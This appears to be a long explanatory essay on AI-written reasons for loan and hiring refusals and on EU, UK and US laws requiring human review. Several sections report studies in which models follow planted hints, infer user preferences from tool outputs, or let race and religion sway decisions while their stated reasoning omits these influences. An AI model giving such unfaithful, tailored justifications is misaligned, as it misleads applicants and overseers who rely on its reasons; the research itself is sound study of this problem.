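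A lender can avoid much of the problem by letting its scorecard decide and using the language model only to word the letter. An employee can then check the letter against the scorecard's points. If the letter mentioned a bankruptcy, the mistake would be obvious, because the scorecard has no such input. If the language model also makes the decision, the employee has no separate calculation to check the letter against.

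### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without looking inside it. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

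Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to test GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, one of Turpin's tests always put the correct multiple-choice answer in the same position. The models then tended to choose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' reasoning supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

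In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still omit what influenced the answer. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

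Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and in 69.7 per cent of those the reasoning acknowledged the hint. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and it varied little with model size but a good deal with the type of hint. The table leaves out the sixth type of hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

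| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag in the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

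The models were least open about following what appeared to be their own earlier answer. An appeal could create the same situation, because Ana's file may contain the first refusal when a model reconsiders her case.

Newer models seem to disclose more, but part of the improvement may come from differences in the tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's, which used blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When Young judged the same 10,276 cases by a second method, the average rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than any single figure.

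These rates are for the chain of thought, which an applicant would not normally see. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases, they appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 0.5 per cent they appeared only in the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, referred to the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces and in none of its 819 answers. Young had only asked the models to choose an option, so they might disclose more in a letter meant to give reasons. But a lender that sends Ana the letter and keeps the reasoning may be withholding the more informative text.

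### Hints that arrive with the paperwork

A lender's software would seldom receive such a plain hint. It would have to work out what the files and emails it retrieved implied. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 15 open-weight models, including large ones released in 2026 such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each of the 5,000 prompts contained a clue about what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the clue was the user's politics. It appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched. The model either read it in a plain summary or had to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

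Gema and colleagues then looked at the answers that matched the user's preference and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor them. All 15 models stated this less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. To measure how often the preference affected an answer without any such statement, the researchers calculated:

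silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions it in 30 per cent of those, 35 per cent of all answers follow it without mentioning it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between preferences given in a message and those found through a tool. A lender's model with access to staff emails might therefore learn that the branch manager wants to lend less, and write Ana a refusal that discusses only her debts.

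### Hiring and lending decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a task closer to a real decision to refuse someone than exam questions or political advice. They had language models choose candidates to interview from real résumés, and changed only the details that signalled race or sex. They also told the models not to discriminate, which worked in a simple version of the task. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

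Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second language model to search the models' stated reasons for references to race or sex, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model whose decision flipped for 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or sex for any of the 63. A rejected candidate also cannot assume which group the bias favours, because *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that racial bias in résumé screening has reversed between generations of models.

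Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision. The software then writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. A single change could be chance, but a clear imbalance between the two directions shows that the factor has an effect. The researchers call the effect unverbalised if the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unverbalised effects of race, sex and religion, and of less expected factors such as how formally the applicant wrote.

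In one pair of loan applications, a sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but wrote that her creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had flipped. Most applicants would have got the same decision regardless of religion. But an applicant refused because of religion would receive a letter about her debts in which every figure was correct and nothing suggested that religion had affected the decision.

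Bias can also affect the reasons when the decision stays the same. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. Each application came in two versions with the same finances, one from a neighbourhood with many minority residents and one from a mostly White neighbourhood with similar incomes. The models had to choose reasons for each refusal from the nine standard codes that American lenders report. Three of the four refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points. There is no code for neighbourhood, so a notice based on the codes could not have shown applicants what made the difference, except perhaps under "Other".

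The fourth model refused both versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. Such differences were often small. In one of the larger gaps, another model gave an average of 2.46 reasons instead of 2.27. But each extra reason is another thing for the applicant to fix before she reapplies, and "Other" gives her nothing to dispute. Instructions to avoid bias widened the gap in the use of "Other". In most places, the fourth model would have passed an audit that counted only approvals and refusals. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related worry, that one of two equally qualified candidates gets a detailed rejection with advice about reapplying while the other gets a single curt sentence.

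### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's computation involves far more than a few paragraphs can report, so any written explanation must omit something. They took reasoning that had failed the test and replaced all of it with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so the reasoning had helped to produce those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

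They also generated many replies to each question, because a hint left out of one summary might appear in another. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 replies mentioned it close to 90 per cent of the time for one model and less than 50 per cent of the time for the other two. Extra replies hardly helped when the hints were in data tags or visual markings.

The figure of 90 per cent could hold even if any single reply were unlikely to mention the hint. If each reply independently has the same chance p of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is about 89 per cent when p is only 13 per cent. Ana would get only one letter, so the chance for a single reply is the relevant one for her.

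Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving a hint out of a model's stated reasoning doesn't make the rest of that reasoning false, and they do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. The distinction between incomplete and false reasoning matters to researchers who study how models work, but less to an applicant. If her refusal letter truthfully discusses her debts but omits the role of her religion, she lacks the information she would need to contest the decision.

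### How people respond to empty and false reasons

Unfaithful reasons do more damage if people readily accept them. In a 1978 experiment that Sarkar cites, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask people at a photocopier whether she could go first. When she had five pages and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she added that she had to make copies, which told them nothing new, 93 per cent agreed, almost as many as when she said she was in a rush. When she had 20 pages, adding that she had to make copies made no difference.

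Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software in 2019. Their 30 participants used an app that recommended meals and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) cites this study in warning that explanations can manipulate people. The study is weak evidence about explanations for refused loans, since the sample was small and little was at stake. The photocopier experiment also suggests that people examine a reason more closely when agreeing would be a bigger burden.

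Language models can write reasons that are more persuasive than empty ones. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) showed 589 people true and false news headlines with a model's verdict and, in some cases, its explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and they strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict alone did. People found logically invalid explanations less credible, but a fluent model will seldom make that kind of mistake in a short letter about someone's debts.

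These experiments measured compliance, trust and belief, but not whether a person who had lost a loan or a benefit would appeal. An explanation could make an appeal more or less likely. A letter that names the missed payment would alert Ana, but one about her "overall credit profile" gives her no fact to check, and it may still sound reasonable enough that she doesn't appeal.

### What the law expects reasons to do

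Courts and public bodies gave reasons for their decisions long before they used software. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four functions those reasons served and argue that machine explanations fulfil only one of them.

Giving reasons can improve the decision itself. An official who has to write down her reasons works more slowly, and may discover that the decision she favoured cannot be defended. She also knows that colleagues or a court may read what she writes. According to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, these benefits do not extend to software, because an explanation that a program adds after making a prediction does not affect that prediction, and an algorithm has no reputation to protect.

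That is true of SHAP, but only partly true of language models that reason before they decide. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no, and showed no measurable bias when they had to reason first. The bias came back when the researchers told the models to be highly selective. Having to write reasons can evidently change what a model decides, but it does not yet do so reliably.

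Reasons also serve due process, the principle that people may answer a decision that affects their rights. They help a person prepare a rebuttal and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and they leave a record for whoever reviews the case. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues object that the usual technical methods of explanation produce only clues, which an expert must interpret. A language model can put those clues into plain words, which makes them easier to read but no more reliable.

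The third function is to acknowledge human agency. An official who gives Ana reasons treats her as someone who can assess them and reply. The official also affirms her own position as someone who acts for reasons and answers for what she does. In *Lost in Translation* (2023), a longer version of the argument, Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone, though they leave the philosophical question open. A lender could answer that it owes Ana this respect even if software drafts the letter, and that it shows respect by taking responsibility for what the letter says. It can do so only if someone at the lender knows whether the letter is right.

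Finally, giving reasons strengthens authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they understand them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think machine explanations do this very well, perhaps better than human ones, and see that as the danger. When an official gives reasons, people have some basis for trusting her decision, because giving those reasons constrained it and opened it to challenge. Generated reasons can create the same trust without having constrained the decision. The researchers conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

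Their conclusion goes too far for systems as simple as Ana's scorecard, where an explanation can be exact, but it is more persuasive for a language model that makes a decision and then writes a justification for it. They admit they have no alternative to offer.

### Ceding judgement in three steps

The dangers of persuasive but unreliable reasons go beyond individual refusals. Generated reasons could gradually take judgement away from everyone involved:

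1. The decision subject accepts a persuasive reason instead of forming her own view of the decision.
2. The official who sends the reason comes to repeat it as her own.
3. The institution loses the ability to give reasons without the software.

The experiments on trust and belief give the first step some support, although people who know the relevant facts are harder to persuade. Sarkar worries that users will accept such explanations without evaluating the logic and evidence themselves.

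Sarkar also describes an example of the second step, in which lawyers in New York submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and that he could find it in legal databases. Officials can make the same mistake, and people who review automated decisions often rely too much on the output. The face experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues suggests that an official may not notice, since their participants sincerely defended choices they had never made. If Ana phones the lender, an employee may tell her with conviction that her profile showed elevated risk, without knowing what a lower-risk profile would have looked like.

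Experts can make this mistake too. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning. In 217 of them, the main claims depended on a model's written reasoning being a true account of how that model worked.

The third step depends on how reasons are used after a case is closed. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that a reason usually states a rule broader than the decision it supports, so it guides later decisions and binds whoever gave it. If the lender tells Ana that a missed payment within the past year rules out a loan, the next applicant can demand the same treatment. A model that composes a plausible reason for each refusal need not follow any such rule. It might refuse one applicant because ten years at the same address suggest that he cannot afford to buy a home, and another because three addresses in ten years suggest instability.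 *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies of this kind in ordinary questions without planted hints, and found that reasoning models are more faithful than others but not entirely faithful. Employees who tried to learn the lender's policy from such refusal letters might not find one. Once the employees who remembered the old policy had left, nobody could tell whether the reason in a new letter was good or only sounded good.

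This last step is a prediction, and there is little evidence for it. A lender could avoid it by fixing its criteria in advance, having employees write their own reasons in a sample of cases before they see the model's, and investigating where the two differ. That would take up some of the staff time the software was meant to save.

### Help for the person who objects

The same fluency can also help the applicant. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should state that it cannot, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Such text can help people think critically even though it reveals nothing about how the model works. He cites research by Danry and colleagues, who found that people judged the logic of statements better when an AI system framed its explanations as questions.

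Ana could also give the refusal letter to a language model of her own and ask what to check. It might suggest comparing her payment history with her bank statements, and draft a request for her file. It would not have to know how the lender's software works. Its suggestions would be useful if they led her to the false entry, and she could confirm the error against her own records. This is a good answer to the first step of the argument, at least for people who think to ask, but someone already convinced by the letter has no reason to ask.

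### Whether officials ever did better

Others reply that human explanations were never very good either. The American law firm Debevoise concedes in a 2025 post, *AI Explainability Explained*, that a language model's explanation of its own answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". But the firm doubts that a loan officer knows how much her view of the economy affected a refusal, or that the members of a hiring committee would agree on why they chose a candidate. It argues that people need only the main factors behind a decision, and asks whether software that could name the two most important ones would be any worse than a person.

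The records of human lenders support part of this reply. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of American mortgage data from 2018 to 2021, which found that lenders gave the unspecified reason "Other" more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants. The financial company that Hamburg's regulator fined had sent boilerplate to the people its software rejected. If it were true, a clear and specific paragraph from a language model would be an improvement on letters like these.

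However, Debevoise's question assumes that the software can correctly name its main factors, and the experiments with race and religion cast doubt on that. A bad form letter also has one advantage over a fluent but false one, because if Ana reads "Other", she knows that nobody has given her a reason and may ask for one.

Software also has the advantage of being easier to test. Arcuschin and colleagues uncovered the role of religion by submitting 2,500 pairs of applications, with only one sentence changed within each pair. Nobody could do that with a loan officer, who would soon recognise the applications. A lender could run such tests on its own model before sending any letters, and a regulator could require it to. Ana cannot run them from home with one letter, so she depends on somebody else having done so.

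## What the law requires of human review

Somebody at the lender has to replace the 10 in Ana's file with 60 and reopen her application. Two kinds of legal rule could bring this about. One requires a person to take part before the lender refuses her. The other lets software refuse her but gives her access to a person afterwards.

Under the GDPR, a lender that gives a person a significant part in a decision generally doesn't have to offer a human review afterward. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that Article 22 does not cover such decisions. If an employee carefully considered Ana's file but believed the false entry, she has no right to a review under that article. She could still use another article to have the entry corrected, but the lender would not then have to reconsider the loan.

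### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 prohibits significant decisions by software alone unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. Ana's lender would probably rely on the contract exception and would have to show that the automated decision was necessary, not just convenient. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an automated decision is not necessary if the organisation could use an effective but less intrusive method. The guidelines accept, for example, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove the clearly unsuitable ones. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion, face tighter limits.

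An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance to be heard and a way to contest the decision. The three belong together because a reviewer who never hears from Ana has no reason to doubt the missed payment. If the organisation relies on a law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

Under Article 22, the human intervention comes from "the controller", here the lender, so Ana cannot insist on an outside reviewer. Another article normally gives the lender a month to tell her what it has done about her request, and allows two more months for complex cases. Neither article specifies what the reviewer must read or how to weigh her evidence.

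### Uber's fraud team

Courts have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being fully automated. The leading Dutch case concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told all four that the decision was final and gave only one of them any details of the allegation.

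Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings. In 2021, a court in Amsterdam accepted that people had made the decisions. As EU Law Analysis (2021) explains, Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not dispute it, and the drivers had not disputed Uber's account of its team. The court therefore refused them information about the algorithm.

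The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result for three of the drivers, and saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side. WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, adds that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

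The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. He did not dispute this, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human involvement plausible. That is a modest test, because an interviewer may be unwilling or unable to change the outcome. But an interview at least lets the driver mention something the software has missed.

The court reached similar conclusions about meaningful oversight in a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Across the cases, the court found that software also made significant decisions when it assigned rides, calculated prices or gave drivers a fraud score. Uber did not fully comply with the ruling against it, and in October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of 584,000 euros,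 according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls the rulings a partial victory for drivers. He objects that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, although an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final choice. For example, once the court accepted that people had been involved in the fourth driver's case, he lost both his claim under Article 22 and his claim to an explanation of the algorithm.

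The difference between the 2021 and 2023 rulings also matters to Ana. If her lender claims that an employee approved the refusal, she should dispute that claim and ask what the employee did. She can't see how the lender handled her application, but the lender should have records.

### The Dutch regulator's test

Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, an employee involved in a decision must have the authority and competence to change it. In March 2025, the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a more practical draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, for consultation. It issued the final version that July. The draft mainly covers human involvement before a decision, but the regulator considers its advice relevant to intervention afterwards too.

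Under the draft, the employee who reviews a decision should be able to consider facts that the algorithm does not use, add missing data and correct mistakes. For example, software may flag a payment as fraud because someone misplaced a comma, or mark a warehouse worker as unproductive on a day when he was at the dentist. If the reviewer cannot take such things into account, the decision may still count as fully automated.

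She also needs to understand broadly how the algorithm works and what mistakes it makes. The draft suggests that a team can share the work if no one person knows enough about both the subject and the software. It cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train employees not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

Formal authority is not enough if employees cannot use it. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees at once that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to change the system. In Poland, staff at public employment offices seldom corrected the system's profiles of unemployed people. A handbook stated that the system would record every correction they made, and a trainer warned them that they would have to explain themselves to the ministry.

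The regulator sets no minimum time for a review, because a suitable time depends on the case. It warns against daily targets and against telling employees to favour the organisation's interests. In one of its invented examples, an insurance intermediary instructs staff not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. This instruction would influence employees before they opened a file, even if they had plenty of information and formal authority.

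Finally, the design of the screen can influence employees. A red risk score may suggest guilt, and whatever they see first may affect how they interpret the rest. The draft suggests having employees decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result. It also suggests adding random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that employees cannot assume every file is suspicious.

Suppose an employee at Ana's lender has to process 200 applications a day, and for Ana's she sees "390: refuse" in red, with one button to confirm. The lender would have trouble calling her review meaningful. It should count as meaningful if she can open the file, ask Ana about the missed payment, correct the entry and approve the loan without asking a manager. A scorecard this simple makes review easier, and the regulator notes that organisations can generally arrange good human involvement for systems that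 follow simple rules.

An organisation can check its reviewers by counting how often they overrule the software, but the regulator treats this figure only as a starting point. If three in every hundred of the software's refusals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would overrule 3 per cent of them, but a careless one could reach the same rate by overruling three correct refusals. The draft therefore also suggests giving reviewers files with deliberate errors to see whether they notice. It warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the software if they fear punishment for mistakes.

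Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a final version with the same four themes as the draft: people, technology, process and governance. The final version is still guidance, so a lender that ignores one item in it has not necessarily broken the law.

Under the draft, a person's involvement is also less meaningful if she only checks a finished result, particularly when she cannot tell how the algorithm reached it, though a thorough check can still be enough. Software can play a substantial part early in the process without making the decision. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised the government that software may select tax returns and benefit applications for closer inspection if a meaningful human assessment follows.

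### The fine of 825 million euros

The largest penalty for breaking Article 22 also concerns Uber, but a different set of deactivations. In 2020, the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and fined Uber 824,990,000 euros on 17 August 2026.

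The case covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The Dutch regulator found that software also permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The announcement by the French regulator CNIL, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

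The legal question here is simpler than in the 2023 case, because the regulator found no human involvement at all, whereas the appeal court had to decide whether Uber's employees had done enough. The regulator's decision also shows that a temporary decision can be significant, because a driver earns nothing through Uber while the account is blocked. The regulator found a second violation because Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

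Uber disputes the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It says that its policies provide for human review and let drivers challenge suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also points out that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That figure is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers one year and one reason, and leaves out drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud.

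Even effective human review after a suspension would not by itself answer the regulator's main charge. Article 22 lets software decide alone only if an exception applies, and even then it requires safeguards such as human review. A driver who gets his account back after a week has still lost a week's income from Uber.

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national regulators. In October 2026, its *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court had given a final ruling. According to CNIL, the Dutch regulator had already fined Uber over other parts of the French complaint, with 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million euros in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

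In another case, a collective claim brought in 2026, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. An employee could hardly review every ride before the passenger gives up waiting, so if the claim brings these decisions under the article, Uber would probably have to rely on an exception and offer human review afterwards.

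### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may use them. The list contains the same three exceptions, but the one for contracts would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

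The proposal would settle the argument about necessity in the lender's favour. Ana could no longer rely on the objection that an employee could easily have read her application and that the lender therefore did not need to let software refuse her. She would keep the rights to human intervention, to give her point of view and to contest the decision, so the proposal would weaken only the protection she has before a decision.

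The proposal would put more of the burden on applicants. Human review before a decision can help everyone, including people who would never complain, but review afterwards helps only those who ask for it. Supporters can argue that lenders already decide most online applications automatically, and that a clear permission is better than a dispute about what is necessary.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, discussed a compromise text in February 2026. Such a text is a step in the negotiations and does not change the law, because the Council and the European Parliament must both adopt an amendment before it can take effect.

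### Britain permits the decision and regulates the review

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but has now relaxed them more than the Commission proposes to. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have let organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, without relying on a contract, a law or consent. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

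In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender could therefore refuse Ana automatically without showing that it needed to automate the decision, but it would have to let her put her case to a person.

The British law also defines a fully automated decision in its text, as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Under the British regulator's guidance on AI, which is older than the new articles, reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. This is close to the Dutch test, so the two countries differ more over when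 an organisation needs a reviewer than over what a good reviewer does.

### A right to review for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has given Ana better protection than Article 22. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. It omits Article 22's word "solely", so the lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee take part before the refusal.

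The consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes an explanation, a chance to give her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. The review of the decision is particularly useful to Ana, because the lender could otherwise correct her payment history and leave the refusal in place without reconsidering it.

The directive covers consumer loans, generally up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. It takes effect through national laws, whose procedures may differ. It does not entitle the consumer to the loan, even if the review goes in her favour. However, a lender that trusts its scorecard would have little reason to refuse Ana once 50 more months, at two points each, have raised her score from 390 to 490.

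### Rules for drivers and for people who post online

The Platform Work Directive uses both kinds of rule. It covers people who work through companies such as Uber, including the self-employed, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and it applies to temporary suspensions like those in the Uber case.

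Afterwards, the worker can request a review of the decision, and the platform must give a precise, well-supported written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation. The directive also requires that employees who oversee the software have the authority to override it. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, which addresses the fear that kept Polish officials from making corrections.

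The Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows an online platform to let software remove a post or suspend an account, but the platform must let the user complain free of charge for at least six months. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, "and not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt.

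Requiring "supervision" is weaker than requiring that a decision be "taken by a human being". It might allow software to draft thousands of answers while an employee checks them, and the article sets no standard for how closely each one must be checked. This may be a reasonable compromise for platforms that receive huge numbers of complaints about single posts, but it would be less reasonable for someone whose business depends on a suspended account.

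### Colorado and California

American states have begun to add a right to human review, which federal lending law lacks. Colorado's SB 26-189 applies from January 2027 to automated systems that influence important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing. It lets people seek human review after an adverse decision, but only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

A company could use that phrase to argue that a review would cost more than the decision is worth to it. People with the smallest claims might then get no review, even when the mistake is easy to correct. Much depends on how the state's attorney general and the courts interpret the limit. Ana has a good argument for a review, because an employee could quickly check whose missed payment it was.

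California's privacy rules, which apply to automated decisions from January 2027, normally require a business to let people opt out if it uses software to replace human judgement in a significant decision. The business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Certain uses in hiring and in allocating work are also exempt from the opt-out requirement.

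The rules define human involvement much as the European regulators do. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by a federal financial privacy law, so a loan applicant like Ana could easily have neither the opt-out nor the appeal.

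A separate California law, SB 947, limits how far employers can rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. It applies from July 2027.

| Law | Who is protected | When a person takes part | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone subject to a significant decision by software alone | Before, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | No right to review if a person was meaningfully involved before |
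| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same group | Afterwards, on request | Software may usually decide first |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | Afterwards, on request | Excludes mortgages and most large loans |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | Before a suspension or termination, and afterwards on request | Covers platform work only |
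| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Users of online platforms | When the platform decides a complaint | Staff need only supervise; small companies are generally exempt |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | People who receive an adverse decision on an important matter | Afterwards, on request | Only if "commercially reasonable" |
| California privacy rules | Consumers subject to a significant decision by software | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Exempts much financial data |
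| California SB 947 | Workers facing discipline or dismissal | Before the decision | Covers employment only |

These laws mostly leave the review to the organisation that made the decision. The Digital Services Act also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, but that body cannot impose a binding settlement. If Ana's lender rejects her proof, she would have to complain to a regulator or an ombudsman, or go to court. Under these rules, she could argue there that the lender's reviewer never opened her bank statements, instead of having to prove that the scorecard is bad.

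## Why an appeal might need a human being

Many of these laws entitle Ana to a human reviewer, but they seldom explain why the reviewer has to be human. Her case is a weak argument for requiring one, because software could compare the name and date of birth on the missed payment with hers, correct the entry and recalculate her score.

Daniel, another invented person, has a harder case. He has an illness that exhausts him, and a public agency pays for a carer to visit him every morning. Each year he fills in a form about what he can do, and software turns his answers into points. This year he answers truthfully that he can wash, dress and cook. He gets 6 points but needs 10, so the software ends his support. But each question on the form covers a single task, and Daniel can do only one of them before he has to lie down. His complaint is that the rule does not fit his illness, even though nothing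 in his file is false and the software applied the rule correctly.

A person could make the first decision about Daniel, hear his appeal, or have another role in the institution, such as approving the points system. An argument for one of these roles may not support the others. Many of the best objections to all three come from *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020). Huq, an American law professor, discusses decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those about welfare and bail, but most of his points apply to Ana's lender too.

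### Someone to answer for the decision

When a person makes a decision, others can ask her why, and blame her if she has no good answer. Software can generate an answer, but it has no job or reputation to lose. If this argument is sound, every decision needs a person who stands behind it. Buijsman describes how responsibility can otherwise get lost after a mistake, when the employee explains that she relied on the system and nobody can find out why the system was wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, although some doubt that responsibility is ever absent.

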